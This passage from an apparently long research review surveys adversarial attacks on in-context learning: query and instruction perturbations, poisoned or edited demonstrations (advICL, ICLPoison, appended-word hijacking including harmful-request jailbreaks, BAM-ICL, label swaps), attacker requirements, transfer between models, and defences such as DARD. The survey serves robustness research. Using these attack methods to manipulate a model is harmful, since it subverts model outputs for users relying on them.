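| Zephyr 7B | 67.1% → 74.2% | 57.2% → 63.7% | 9.9 → 10.5 |
| Vicuna 30B | 65.2% → 65.0% | 57.8% → 63.5% | 7.4 → 1.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 69.3% → 74.2% | 58.6% → 62.7% | 10.7 → 11.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.9% → 75.5% | 61.4% → 69.8% | 10.5 → 5.7 |

The explanations helped Mistral, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 more on the adversarial questions than on the ordinary ones. Zephyr and Llama 2 improved by about as much on both, which looks like a general gain in the task. The two sets contain different questions, and the adversarial ones may simply be harder, so the gap between a model's scores on them doesn't directly measure the damage from an attack.

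When He and colleagues shuffled the explanations so that they no longer matched their examples, GPT-3.5 did worse than with no explanations. Human-written explanations improved the overall average only for Mistral and GPT-3.5. In the cases the researchers examined, a model given human-written explanations often repeated the question instead of explaining the answer.

He and colleagues also tried three methods that match demonstrations, given without explanations, to each query. Choosing the examples most similar in meaning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on SNLI from 71.9% to 75.0% but lowered its adversarial accuracy from 61.4% to 58.1%. The best method on SNLI, which selects a varied set that covers the content of the query, reached 77.4% on SNLI and 59.5% on the adversarial sets. With Zephyr, the same method raised accuracy by 12.8 points on SNLI and 2.5 on the adversarial sets. All three methods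 picked from ordinary examples. Choosing them by similarity is risky because an adversarial query can closely resemble an ordinary one that has a different answer.

Zhuo and colleagues instead chose varied demonstrations by sorting the available GeoQuery questions into 50 clusters based on their wording and taking one from each. With these demonstrations, Codex scored 85.6% on clean questions and 77.7% on altered ones, a drop of 7.9 points. With the 50 questions that were most predictable to another language model, it scored 70.8% and 45.7%, a drop of 25.1 points. The choice of demonstrations can affect both clean accuracy and how far accuracy falls when questions are altered.

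It is less clear whether clustering reduces the damage compared with random selection. In this comparison, random selection gave 74.2% accuracy on clean queries and 66.6% on attacked ones, a drop of 7.6 points. The earlier run with 50 random demonstrations had the same attacked accuracy but a clean accuracy of 84.6%, a drop of 18 points. Depending on which run is typical, clustering either made no difference to the damage or cut it by more than half.

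### When the attack is on the instruction

An attacker can also alter the instruction and leave the demonstrations and query unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested this in *PromptRobust* with seven attacks on six models, using prompts with either no demonstrations or three random ones. They searched for new edits against each prompt, except on GPT-4, where they reused edits found against ChatGPT because a new search would have cost too much.

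Performance fell by a relative average of 33% with zero-shot prompts and 21% with few-shot prompts, so an initial accuracy of 80% would drop to about 54% and 63%, respectively. The benefit was large for some tasks. When models judged whether two questions were duplicates, few-shot prompts reduced the loss from 43% to 16%. On WNLI, a small inference test, the loss was 36% zero-shot and 37% few-shot. This contradicts the paper's statement that few-shot prompts were more robust on every dataset. The averages also combine very different models, from Vicuna, which lost 69%, to GPT-4, which lost 8%.

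It makes sense that demonstrations help when the instruction is garbled, because the model can still work out the task from them. But they can't make up for a damaged query in the same way, because they don't contain its content. The *PromptRobust* result therefore supports the claim that few-shot prompts are less sensitive to the wording of the instruction, but is only weak evidence about query attacks.

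*Are All Prompt Components Value-Neutral?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests newer models by attacking each part of a longer prompt separately. The task statement and background information were more vulnerable than the model's assigned role ("You are a medical expert") or the output format. On medical questions, the most effective attack succeeded 65% of the time against GPT-4o and 67% against Claude 3.7. These rates are not comparable with the success rates above, because they are shares of all questions, not just those the models first answered correctly, and because some of the edits delete a whole part of the prompt. The study also does not compare prompts with and without demonstrations.

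### Newer models

Few published experiments compare zero-shot and few-shot prompts under attack on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest is *Robustness of Prompting* (Mu, Chu and colleagues, 2025), which includes two early reasoning models, o1-mini and o3-mini. These models work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4o altered the test questions by scrambling letters, substituting lookalike characters, reordering words, swapping in words that sound alike, and adding irrelevant facts. It didn't search for versions that made the tested model fail, so these changes are disturbances rather than attacks in the strict sense.

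The table gives accuracy on AQUA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics questions. The last two columns are averages over the five alterations.

| Model | Clean, no demonstrations | Altered, no demonstrations | Altered, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 74.0% | 56.6% | 58.8% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 75.5% | 76.7% |
| o1-mini | 83.5% | 82.7% | 82.8% |
| o3-mini | 85.4% | 83.1% | 83.2% |

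Worked examples made almost no difference to the two reasoning models, which had lost little accuracy even without them. This fits the earlier finding that some recent models gain nothing from demonstrations in mathematics. With about 250 questions, differences of a point or two could be chance, and worked examples raised accuracy on some individual alterations and lowered it on others. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 70.9% on scrambled letters but rose from 71.7% to 78.0% on lookalike characters.

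Mu and colleagues propose a method that first prompts the model to correct the question, then prompts it for the answer using an automatically written instruction and corrected examples. On six arithmetic sets, the method raised GPT-3.5-turbo's accuracy from 77.5% to 82.2% with scrambled letters and from 58.9% to 74.0% with irrelevant facts, compared with 84.3% on clean questions. For spelling errors, most of the gain came from correcting the question. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, correction alone raised accuracy from 69.1% to 73.8%, and the full method reached 73.9%. They report clean accuracy only for the plain prompt, so part of the gain could again come from a general improvement that would also raise accuracy on clean questions.

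More capable models still lose accuracy when the query is corrupted. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added random keyboard errors to a tenth of the words in four sets of reasoning questions. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 90.8% to 81.5% with its reasoning mode off and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it on. The experiment doesn't vary the number of demonstrations, but it suggests a limit on how much they could help, at least in mathematics. Among GSM8K problems that four smaller models had first answered correctly, swapping neighbouring characters led to a wrong answer 77% of the time when the swap was in a number and 33% of the time otherwise. If the swap turns 48 into 84, the model may solve the altered problem correctly, but no demonstration can tell it what the original number was.

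## How can changing only the demonstrations change the answer?

Editing a demonstration can disrupt the pattern that the model picks up from its examples, and so change its answer even when the query stays the same. On small models from 2023 and earlier, such edits often reduced accuracy to almost zero. There is far less evidence about current models.

He, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning for In-context Learning*, looked at the effect inside the model. Each layer of a language model represents the text read so far as a list of numbers, called a hidden state. When they added random noise to the hidden states of LLaMA2-7B at the end of a five-shot prompt, its accuracy on SST-2 fell, and it fell further when the noise was in every layer than in just one. An attacker can't normally reach the hidden states, but can pick words that move them. Their attack, ICLPoison, replaces a demonstration's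 text $x_i$ with the allowed version $x_i'$ that achieves

$$\max_{x_i'} \; \min_{l} \; \left\| \frac{h_l(x_i)}{\|h_l(x_i)\|} - \frac{h_l(x_i')}{\|h_l(x_i')\|} \right\|,$$

where $h_l$ is the hidden state in layer $l$. The inner minimum picks the layer that moved least, so a good edit has to move all of them. The demonstration keeps its original, correct label.

### The same search, aimed at the demonstrations

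The advICL attack by Wang, Liu and colleagues works much like TextFooler but can't change the query, the instruction or the labels. For each word in the demonstrations, starting with the most influential, it tries inserting a letter, deleting one, swapping two, or replacing the whole word with a similar one. It keeps the edit that most lowers the model's score for the correct answer to the query, as long as the demonstration stays within the similarity limit of 0.8.

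In one case, LLaMA-7B classified the query, a short biography of a footballer, as "Athlete" with 89% confidence. After a few misspellings were added to demonstrations on topics such as a Romanian river and a rock band's record, the model's top answer was "Artist", with 48% confidence.

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL, LLaMA-7B and Vicuna-7B with one, four and eight randomly chosen demonstrations. The datasets were SST-2, RTE (whether one sentence follows from another), TREC (what kind of answer a question needs) and DBpedia (sorting encyclopedia articles into 14 categories). On DBpedia, the attack success rate against LLaMA-7B rose from 59.39% with one demonstration to 97.72% with eight.

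The limit of 0.8 applies to each demonstration separately because a limit on the whole prompt lets the program change one demonstration heavily and leave the rest alone. On SST-2, annotators judged 88% to 90% of the altered prompts coherent, grammatical and fluent under the separate limits, and 65% to 74% under a single overall limit. Even the lower percentages seem high for text with deliberate misspellings.

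Some of the highest attack success rates come from models that could barely do the task. With eight clean demonstrations, GPT2-XL scored 57.8% on RTE, where guessing would get about half right, and the attack succeeded 97.7% of the time. With a simpler template on SST-2, the same model scored 49.8% and the attack succeeded 95.9% of the time. A small change can flip the output of a model that gives two answers nearly equal probability, so these results reflect GPT2-XL's ability at the task more than its robustness.

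### More demonstrations or a larger budget?

Wang, Liu and colleagues conclude that in-context learning becomes less robust as the number of demonstrations grows. When they increased the number from one to eight, the attack's success rate rose for all 12 combinations of model and dataset, and accuracy under attack fell in 11 of them. GPT2-XL's accuracy under attack on SST-2 dropped from 51.0% to 11.2%, although its clean accuracy rose slightly. The exception was LLaMA-7B on SST-2, where accuracy under attack stayed at 40% and the success rate rose only because clean accuracy had risen.

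However, the attacker also had more text to edit. Suppose each demonstration has ten words that the program may change, with four possible edits for each. Counting the option of leaving a word alone, one demonstration has $5^{10}$ versions, or about ten million, and a set of eight has $5^{80}$, or about $8 \times 10^{55}$. The program tries only a tiny fraction of these, but the number it tries also grows, from about 50 for one demonstration to about 400 for eight, including the deletions it uses to rank the words.

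Wang, Liu and colleagues make a claim about how $R_D(\theta, D)$ changes with the size of $D$, but their edit budget $B(D)$ also grows with $D$. A fairer test would allow the same total number of edits at every size, or let the attacker alter one demonstration while the others stay clean. They did neither, so their results show that eight corrupted demonstrations are worse than one, but not that adding seven clean ones would do any harm.

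### One corrupted set for many queries

Standard advICL builds a new set of demonstrations for every query, which requires the strong attacker assumed in the definition of $R_D$, one who knows the query and its right answer. Wang, Liu and colleagues also built a transferable version, which prepares one set in advance. It runs the search on each of 15 sample queries that the model answers correctly, starting each time from the demonstrations as altered so far. It keeps a change only if the model then gets more of the 15 wrong. After three rounds, the attacker can put the finished set in front of queries that were not used in the search.

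On DBpedia with eight demonstrations, the transferable version of advICL had a success rate of 72.32% on unseen queries. Demonstration sets that standard advICL had made for a single query had a success rate of only 32.96% when reused on other queries. On SST-2 with one demonstration, reusing these single-query sets raised accuracy from 66.6% to 72.0%.

The table compares LLaMA-7B's attacked accuracy under the two versions.

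| Dataset | New set per query, 1 shot | New set per query, 8 shots | Fixed set, 1 shot | Fixed set, 8 shots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | 28.8% | 1.8% | 17.1% | 21.7% |
| SST-2 | 40.0% | 40.2% | 56.3% | 55.3% |
| TREC | 31.0% | 5.4% | 43.4% | 29.7% |
| RTE | 16.4% | 0.0% | 53.3% | 57.7% |

On RTE with eight demonstrations, an attacker who knows the query can make the model fail every time, while an attacker using a fixed set of demonstrations lowers accuracy only from 63.9% to 57.7%. The trend with more demonstrations also largely disappears when the set is fixed. Under attack, LLaMA-7B was more accurate with eight demonstrations than with one on DBpedia and RTE, about the same on SST-2, and less accurate only on TREC. The attack's success rate on SST-2 still increased from 15% to 41%, again because clean accuracy rose.

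In the DBpedia row, the fixed set with one demonstration reduced accuracy to 17.1%, while the tailored sets reduced it only to 28.8%. This looks wrong, because an attacker who can choose a new set for every query could always choose the fixed one, so tailoring should do at least as much damage. The two experiments used different samples, and clean accuracy was lower in the fixed-set experiment (63.2% against 71.0%), which may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably because the tailored search goes through the words only once and misses edits that the fixed-set search finds in its repeated rounds. If so, the true worst-case accuracy is lower than some of the tailored figures.

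### Steering the model to a chosen answer

advICL is an untargeted attack, in which any wrong answer counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular answer $t$. The two kinds of attack search for different things:

$$\text{untargeted: } \min_{D' \in B(D)} p_\theta(y \mid D', x) \qquad\quad \text{targeted: } \max_{D' \in B(D)} p_\theta(t \mid D', x)$$

Targeted and untargeted attacks differ little on a single query with two possible answers, but they differ a lot across many queries. If an attacker makes the model label every review positive in a set of 50 positive and 50 negative reviews, the model still gets 50% right, whereas a perfect untargeted attack would bring its accuracy to zero. Overall accuracy makes a targeted attack look weaker than it is, so it is better to report accuracy separately for each correct answer.

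*Hijacking Large Language Models via Adversarial In-Context Learning* (Qiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023, since revised) describes an attack that changes only the demonstrations, by adding one or two unrelated words to the end of each one's text. A program shortlists candidate words using gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would affect the target answer's probability. It then tries each candidate in the prompt and keeps the best one. For film reviews, the program needed only two sample queries to find words that then worked on 1,000 others.

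The target was "positive", so the damage is to the negative reviews. These are the accuracies on negative SST-2 reviews, before and after the attack:

| Model | 2 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B | 87.8% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 0.2% |
| LLaMA-7B | 86.3% → 0.4% | 92.4% → 0.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 81.2% → 42.2% | 82.6% → 0.8% |
| LLaMA-13B | 76.4% → 37.8% | 90.0% → 0.0% |

With eight demonstrations, all four models classified almost every review as positive. The added words also worked with other sets of demonstrations, and words found using one collection of film reviews worked on another.

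Qiang and colleagues conclude, like Wang, Liu and colleagues, that more demonstrations make a model easier to attack. But their attack adds words to every demonstration, so an eight-shot prompt contains four times as many added words as a two-shot prompt. Some of their results also don't fit this conclusion on AG's News, where the model sorts articles by topic and the attack tried to make it answer "tech". LLaMA-7B's accuracy under attack on sports articles rose from 20.0% with four demonstrations to 56.0% with eight, and on world news it rose from 0.0% to 29.6%.

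Qiang and colleagues call the added words imperceptible. An automatic check for surprising text would have trouble finding them, since the altered prompts scored close to clean ones, but a person reading the demonstrations could well notice that each review ends with a word unrelated to the film.

### Diluting the attack with clean demonstrations

As a defence, Qiang and colleagues added an equal number of clean demonstrations before or after the corrupted ones. They also tried Onion, a filter that deletes words that seem out of place. The table shows accuracy on negative SST-2 reviews with four corrupted demonstrations.

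| Model | No attack | Attack | Clean ones before | Clean ones after | Word filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 81.4% | 19.0% | 69.6% | 17.8% | 67.4% |
| LLaMA-13B | 88.0% | 13.4% | 68.4% | 13.2% | 23.6% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 91.6% | 8.2% | 41.8% | 43.8% | 8.0% |

This comes close to the missing experiment on the number of demonstrations. Vicuna-7B got 0.8% of negative reviews right with eight corrupted demonstrations, and 69.6% with four corrupted ones after four clean ones. The prompts had the same number of demonstrations, so length alone can't explain the vulnerability. (The comparison favours the defence somewhat, because the program had chosen its words without the clean demonstrations in the prompt. An attacker who expected them might do better.)

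The best position for the clean demonstrations is less clear. On reviews, they helped Vicuna-7B and LLaMA-13B only when they came first. In a separate test on harmful requests, they worked much better last. The attack got harmful answers from Vicuna-7B 97.2% of the time without clean demonstrations, 86.0% with them before the corrupted ones, and 4.3% with them after. An instruction to be helpful and safe made no difference (97.8%). Qiang and colleagues offer attention maps as an explanation for the review results, since the model attended most to the demonstrations at the front. That can't fully explain the effect of order if the last ones matter most for harmful requests.

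*ICLShield* (Ren et al., 2025) defends against demonstrations with hidden triggers by using confidence and similarity scores to favour clean examples. Ren et al. report that the defence also works on closed models such as GPT-4.

### Sharing out a limited budget

*BAM-ICL* (Chu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the attacker one budget for the whole set of demonstrations. The attacker must also edit each demonstration before seeing the next.

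The attack has two stages. Beforehand, the program practises on similar data, editing all the demonstrations at once to see where changes do the most damage. It works with embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents words. If $e_i$ is the embedding of demonstration $i$ and $\delta_i$ the change to it, that demonstration's share of the budget is

$$\gamma_i = \frac{\|\delta_i\| / \|e_i\|}{\sum_j \|\delta_j\| / \|e_j\|}.$$

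If the practice run changes the first of three demonstrations by 30% of its length and the other two by 10% each, the first gets 60% of the budget and the others 20% each. During the real attack, as each demonstration arrives, the program uses that demonstration's share to alter the numbers that represent it, then turns them back into nearby words. It changes at most three words or word pieces per demonstration.

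With three demonstrations on SST-2, this attack succeeded 36.9% of the time against OPT-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, compared with 29.3% when every demonstration got an equal share. An attacker who could see and edit all the demonstrations together succeeded 57.5% of the time.

Because Chu and colleagues varied the budget and the number of demonstrations separately, their results also bear on which of the two matters more. These are the success rates against the smaller OPT-1.3B on SST-2:

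| Total budget | Words changed per demonstration | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most allowed | 28.0% | 30.5% |
| High | Most allowed | 48.1% | 51.5% |
| High | Fewest allowed | 10.0% | 10.3% |

Doubling the number of demonstrations added at most about three points, while the larger budget added about 20 and the extra words almost 40. A longer prompt still helps the attacker somewhat, because the limit on changed words applies to each demonstration, not to the whole prompt.

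One reason to be careful with this paper is that, in its main results, clean accuracy rises by exactly 2.00 points between three and 12 demonstrations in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. Independent measurements would almost never produce identical increases.

Some of the edits are large. In one example from Chu and colleagues, a review that calls a film unfunny is edited to call it hilarious but keeps the label "negative". They selected and adapted their examples for clarity, so the typical edit may be milder. Reversing the meaning of a text while keeping its label has much the same effect as flipping the label. A model that follows such demonstrations is learning exactly the pattern they show, and it is hard to call that a failure to resist small changes.

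### What the attacker needs

| Attack | Goal | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| advICL | Any wrong answer | The query, its right answer and the model's score for each answer |
| advICL, transferable version | Any wrong answer | 15 sample queries with answers, and the model's scores |
| Qiang and colleagues | A chosen answer | The model's gradients and a few sample queries |
| BAM-ICL | Any wrong answer | Gradients, and examples of the same task |
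| ICLPoison | Lower accuracy in general | An open model as a stand-in, and some of the stored examples |

All five also require a way to edit the demonstrations. An attacker who already knows the query and can edit the prompt, as advICL assumes, could often just change the instruction. advICL is more useful for testing worst-case robustness than for modeling a likely attack.

Qiang and colleagues assume the attacker is the model's publisher, who adds the words where users can't see them. A publisher has simpler options, such as training the model to misbehave. The attack would be more worrying if an outsider could use an openly available model to find the words, then plant them in someone else's examples.

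BAM-ICL is harder to classify. Chu and colleagues describe an attacker who can't see inside the model and who steers it towards a specified answer. But their program is untargeted, because it maximises the error on the right answer. It also uses gradients, so an outsider would have to run it on a substitute model and hope that the demonstrations also work on the real one. Chu and colleagues report that demonstrations made against OPT had a similar success rate against DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. Shuffling the demonstrations weakens the attack, because each one's share of the budget depends on its position.

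ICLPoison makes the most plausible assumptions about the attacker, who controls part of a collection of examples but doesn't know which model will use them, how many it will be given, or what the query will be. The attack is therefore developed on an open model with a made-up query. He, Xu and colleagues report that it lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 10%, far less than the near-total failures of small models under attackers who know more. In *Fooling GPT with adversarial in-context examples for text classification*, Ranjan, Sun and colleagues report losses of up to 50% from slight edits to the examples.

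The newest models that these attacks on classification have been tested against are DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.2-1B, both from 2024. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) tests newer models, Qwen 3.5 and Gemma-4. It uses altered demonstrations that are still correct, mostly taken from existing collections, and does not search for the most damaging edits.

It is unclear whether newer models would do better or worse. They might ignore a few misspelled reviews because they can judge sentiment without demonstrations, or they might follow a corrupted pattern more faithfully, as GPT-4 did with backdoors. In *ICL-Evader*, He, Huang and colleagues (January 2026) still described the robustness of in-context learning against realistic threats as largely unexplored.

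## Does a model that resists one kind of attack resist the other?

A model that resists one kind of attack does not reliably resist the other. Yu and colleagues attacked the query, the demonstrations and the store the demonstrations came from, using the same model weights each time. When they changed how the model used its examples, the success rate of one query attack barely changed, but that of one demonstration attack more than tripled.

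Most of their tests use LLaMA-2-7B and eight-shot prompts. The six datasets are SST-2, RTE and TREC, which the advICL experiments also used, plus MR (film reviews), CR (product reviews) and MNLI (inference, like RTE). These tests fill in one row of the crossed design described earlier, a single model with several kinds of prompt, for both kinds of attack.

### Three ways of using stored examples

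The simplest method picks demonstrations at random from the training examples. Yu and colleagues repeated it with three random draws and averaged the results.

Yu and colleagues tested retrieval-based in-context learning with three retrievers, which are programs that match stored examples to each query. BM25 matches texts by shared words, while SBERT and Instructor turn each text into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Retrieval raised average clean accuracy from 79.90% to between 81.36% and 83.17%.

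The remaining method adds a nearest-neighbour vote. In advance, a program runs each stored example through the model after a few demonstrations, one for each possible answer, and records the probability of every possible next word. It later does the same for the query. To compare the query's probabilities $p$ with a stored record $q_i$, it uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p \,\|\, q_i) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q_i(v)},$$

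which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they move apart. The $m$ closest records, a set called $N_m$, each vote for their own label $y_i$. The program then mixes the vote with the model's own output for the prompt $P$:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y \in Y} \Big[ (1 - \alpha)\, p_\theta(y \mid P) + \alpha\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i \in N_m} \mathbf{1}\{y_i = y\} \Big], \qquad \alpha = 0.2.$$

Suppose the model gives "negative" 0.6 and "positive" 0.4, and all four neighbours are positive. If the neighbours' vote has a weight of 0.2, the scores become 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for "negative" and 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.52 for "positive", so the vote changes the answer. If the model had given "negative" 0.7, the scores would be 0.56 and 0.44, and the answer would stay "negative". At this weight, even a unanimous vote can change the answer only when the model's two probabilities are less than 0.25 apart.

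### The same weights under seven attacks

Three of the attacks change the query. TextBugger mainly introduces typos, TextFooler swaps in near-synonyms, and BERT-Attack uses the older model BERT to generate replacements that fit the context. Another three change the demonstrations, and the last puts irrelevant examples in the store. The table gives average success rates over the six datasets, with Instructor as the retriever.

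| Attack | What changes | Random demonstrations | Nearest-neighbour vote | Retrieved demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | Query | 53.56% | 52.73% | 50.10% |
| TextFooler | Query | 55.65% | 53.13% | 52.42% |
| BERT-Attack | Query | 67.74% | 63.86% | 59.82% |
| advICL | Texts of demonstrations | 24.13% | 77.20% | 31.25% |
| Label swap | Labels of demonstrations | 88.78% | 65.20% | 88.87% |
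| Label swap, counts kept | Labels of demonstrations | 59.84% | 61.40% | 56.42% |
| Irrelevant examples | Half of the stored examples | 4.00% | 6.11% | 5.23% |

TextBugger succeeds about equally often with random demonstrations and with the nearest-neighbour vote. But advICL, which searches for damaging edits to the demonstrations, succeeds 24% of the time with random demonstrations and 77% with the vote. Clean accuracy is almost identical (79.90% and 79.98%), so this gap doesn't come from different denominators, which are a problem in other comparisons of success rates. Under advICL, the model still answers about 61% of queries correctly with random demonstrations and about 17% with the vote. Testing only TextBugger would not have revealed this difference, and neither would the average over all seven attacks, which is 50.53% for random demonstrations and 54.18% for the vote.

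The near-tie under TextBugger holds without CR, with attack success of 57.2% against random demonstrations and 59.3% against the nearest-neighbour vote. For CR, the main results put TextBugger's success against the vote at 19.87%, but the accuracies in the appendix imply 68%. The appendix appears to be wrong, because it gives the same accuracy of 29.4% for all three query attacks at every number of demonstrations, and several of its clean accuracies for CR match those for TREC to the last digit.

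Yu and colleagues attribute the vote's weakness to how it compares texts. A small edit to the demonstrations can move the query relative to the stored records, giving it different neighbours. That can't be the whole explanation, since the vote has only a fifth of the weight and can't overturn a confident answer. The model's own output probably changes as well. The nearest-neighbour method also differs from the random method in more than the vote, because it puts only one demonstration per possible answer in the prompt.

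### Is the vote part of the model?

A fair objection to using the nearest-neighbour result is that the vote is a separate program attached to the model, so any fragility in the vote is weak evidence about whether the model has one kind of robustness or two.

Retrieval avoids most of this problem. A retriever also sits outside the model, but it only chooses which text goes into the prompt. The answer then comes entirely from the model's weights, as it does with random demonstrations.

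With Instructor, the average success rate of the three query attacks fell by 4.87 points, from 58.98% to 54.11%. The success rate of advICL rose by about seven points. This is a much smaller change than with the vote, but the two kinds of robustness moved in opposite directions. The accuracies agree:

| LLaMA-2-7B, average accuracy | Random | Retrieved (Instructor) |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 79.9% | 82.6% |
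| Query attacks | 33.4% | 38.7% |
| advICL | 60.7% | 57.1% |

Retrieval raised accuracy under query attacks by about twice as much as it raised clean accuracy, so it seems to do more than make the model better at the task. Accuracy under advICL fell, even though clean accuracy rose. With retrieval, advICL succeeded more often on five of the six datasets, with SST-2 the exception, and query attacks succeeded less often on five, with no real change on MR.

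Yu and colleagues suggest that a query attack exploits what the model learned in training, and that similar demonstrations give the model extra evidence about the task. Relying on that evidence becomes a weakness when someone tampers with the demonstrations. This explanation seems plausible, though their experiments don't test it.

The figures for query attacks may slightly overstate the robustness of retrieval-based prompting. In the examples Yu and colleagues print, the demonstrations are the same before and after the attack, which suggests that the retriever chose them for the original query. A working application would search with the altered query. With retrieval, the demonstrations are a function $D(x)$ of the query $x$, so an attacker who changes $x$ to $x'$ may also change $D(x)$ to $D(x')$. One edit could then both confuse the model and bring in less useful examples.

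Yu and colleagues also set tighter limits on advICL than the original attack had. It could change at most 15% of the words, and on RTE and MNLI it could edit only the shorter of the two sentences in each demonstration. In one case it changed "slovenia has 5.5 million inhabitants" to "5.5 billion" in a demonstration labelled "false". The label was still correct, but the model's answer to a query about a dispute over territorial waters changed from true to false. With random demonstrations on RTE, the attack succeeded only 14% of the time. Wang and colleagues, who built advICL, had reduced the older LLaMA-7B to 0% accuracy on RTE, so the low rates for random demonstrations partly reflect a weaker attack.

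### Swapped labels and irrelevant examples

Label flipping doesn't follow the same pattern as advICL. In the label-swap attack, a program replaces each demonstration's label in turn with a meaningless word to measure how much the model's output depends on that label. Starting with the most influential label, it substitutes a wrong one and keeps the change if the right answer to the query becomes less probable. It stops when the model's answer is wrong or the budget runs out. A stricter variant must keep the number of demonstrations with each label unchanged, so changing one "positive" to "negative" requires the reverse change in another demonstration.

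Retrieval made the unrestricted attack slightly more successful with BM25 and SBERT (90.59% and 91.22%, against 88.78% with random demonstrations) and made no difference with Instructor. The stricter variant became less successful with all three retrievers. The three demonstration attacks had an average success rate of 57.6% with random demonstrations and between 57.1% and 59.1% with retrieval. The claim that retrieval makes demonstration attacks more successful therefore depends almost entirely on advICL.

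Much of the disagreement comes from TREC, where the stricter swap succeeded 40.58% of the time against random demonstrations but only 3.35% of the time against demonstrations retrieved with Instructor. Without TREC, the stricter swap's average success rates would be 66.5% and 67.0%, respectively, so Instructor's apparent advantage would disappear. The drop on TREC may occur because similar questions there often need the same kind of answer. If all the retrieved demonstrations have the same label, a swap that preserves the label counts cannot change any labels. With Instructor, the unrestricted swap's success rate on TREC also fell, from 65.56% to 44.97%, but advICL's rose from 18.69% to 31.31%.

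The nearest-neighbour vote did badly against advICL but did better than random demonstrations against the unrestricted swap (65.20% versus 88.78%). Even $R_D$ therefore depends on the attack. A method can be robust to changed labels but fragile to changed texts, or the reverse.

It is also debatable how much of the label-swap damage is a failure of the model, since a model that follows eight mislabeled examples is partly following the prompt. Yu and colleagues asked students to answer 100 RTE items using only the context provided. The students were right 82% to 87% of the time when the query had been attacked, 81% under advICL, 75% under the stricter label swap and 63% under the unrestricted one. The 88% used for comparison appears to be the model's accuracy on the original items, so it is unclear exactly how much accuracy the students lost. Still, wrong labels clearly misled them more than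 the other edits did.

The irrelevant-example attack replaces half of the stored examples with sentences of similar length from news articles. Its average success rate was 4% to 6% for every method. This suggests that irrelevant examples do little harm, but the attack didn't search for the most distracting sentences, so it is a much weaker test than the other six.

### Reusing attacks on other models

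Yu and colleagues also attacked LLaMA-2-13B, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B directly, though only on RTE. Most of the attacks still worked. Vicuna was especially sensitive to TextBugger and advICL, one attack of each kind, while Gemma was unusually vulnerable to altered demonstrations. Five models on one dataset are too few to show whether models that resist one kind of attack also tend to resist the other.

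An attack transfers if altered text that fools one model also fools another. Transfer lets an attacker run thousands of trials on a free model and then send only the finished text to the real target. Yu and colleagues found that most attacks transferred between models of similar size, with success rates of 15% to 40%, but that advICL did not transfer at all.

Wang and colleagues found that altered demonstrations could be reused on unseen queries to the same model. The two results are compatible because the search chooses misspellings for their effect on one model's probabilities, and that effect may be stable across queries but differ between models. The failure also doesn't apply to every demonstration attack, since the BAM-ICL and ICLPoison experiments described earlier both report transfer to larger models.

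Label swaps transferred less well to instruction-tuned models, such as Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that instruction tuning makes a model less sensitive to its demonstrations. Without a check that these models were using the labels at all, the weaker transfer could mean either that they are robust to the attack or that they weren't using the labels.

Larger models did better against transferred attacks. Within the LLaMA-2 family, the attacks' average success rate was six points lower against the 70B model than against the 13B model. But the attacks were developed on a smaller model, because running a new search against the 70B model would have taken too much compute. Some of the difference may be due to the attacks fitting the larger model less well.

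Mixtral-8×7B was an exception, because its instruction-tuned version was at least as vulnerable as the much smaller Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network. Yu and colleagues suggest that the router may send an altered word to an unsuitable part, but they didn't look inside the router to check.

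Later work also finds that query-style attacks transfer between models. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) uses language models to write natural-looking adversarial texts, and reports that these fool models not used in the attack. *SEEM* (2025) edits the description of a software tool so that a model will choose that tool over others. Descriptions made against GPT-3.5-turbo worked well on the smaller Vicuna and Llama models, but those made against the small models had little effect on GPT-3.5. If this holds more widely, tests that reuse attacks from small models will tend to overstate the robustness of large ones.

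### Putting attacked examples in the store

Yu and colleagues use retrieval to defend against query attacks without changing the model's weights. Their method, DARD (Demonstration Augmentation Retrieval Defences), runs TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack on the stored training examples, keeps the altered versions that fool the model, and adds them to the store with their correct labels. The retriever can then find examples with similar distortions when an attacked query arrives.

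The retriever had to be limited to one version of each example per prompt, either the original or an altered one. Without this limit, it filled the prompt with near-copies of the same example, and both accuracy and robustness fell.

The table shows the results on RTE, averaged over the three query attacks.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, BM25 | 71.48% | 18.53% | 74.08% |
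| DARD, BM25 | 74.39% | 27.51% | 63.01% |
| None, SBERT | 72.20% | 8.51% | 88.21% |
| DARD, SBERT | 74.16% | 30.68% | 58.53% |
| None, Instructor | 73.29% | 12.85% | 82.47% |
| DARD, Instructor | 71.38% | 20.20% | 71.70% |
| Adversarial training | 77.22% | 30.53% | 60.47% |

The DARD defence lowered the attack success rate with every retriever. Yu and colleagues report a 15-point reduction, but that figure compares DARD using SBERT with an undefended model using BM25. Compared with undefended SBERT, the reduction is about 30 points. They also tested randomly adding or deleting words, which needs less compute but changed the success rate by less than three points.

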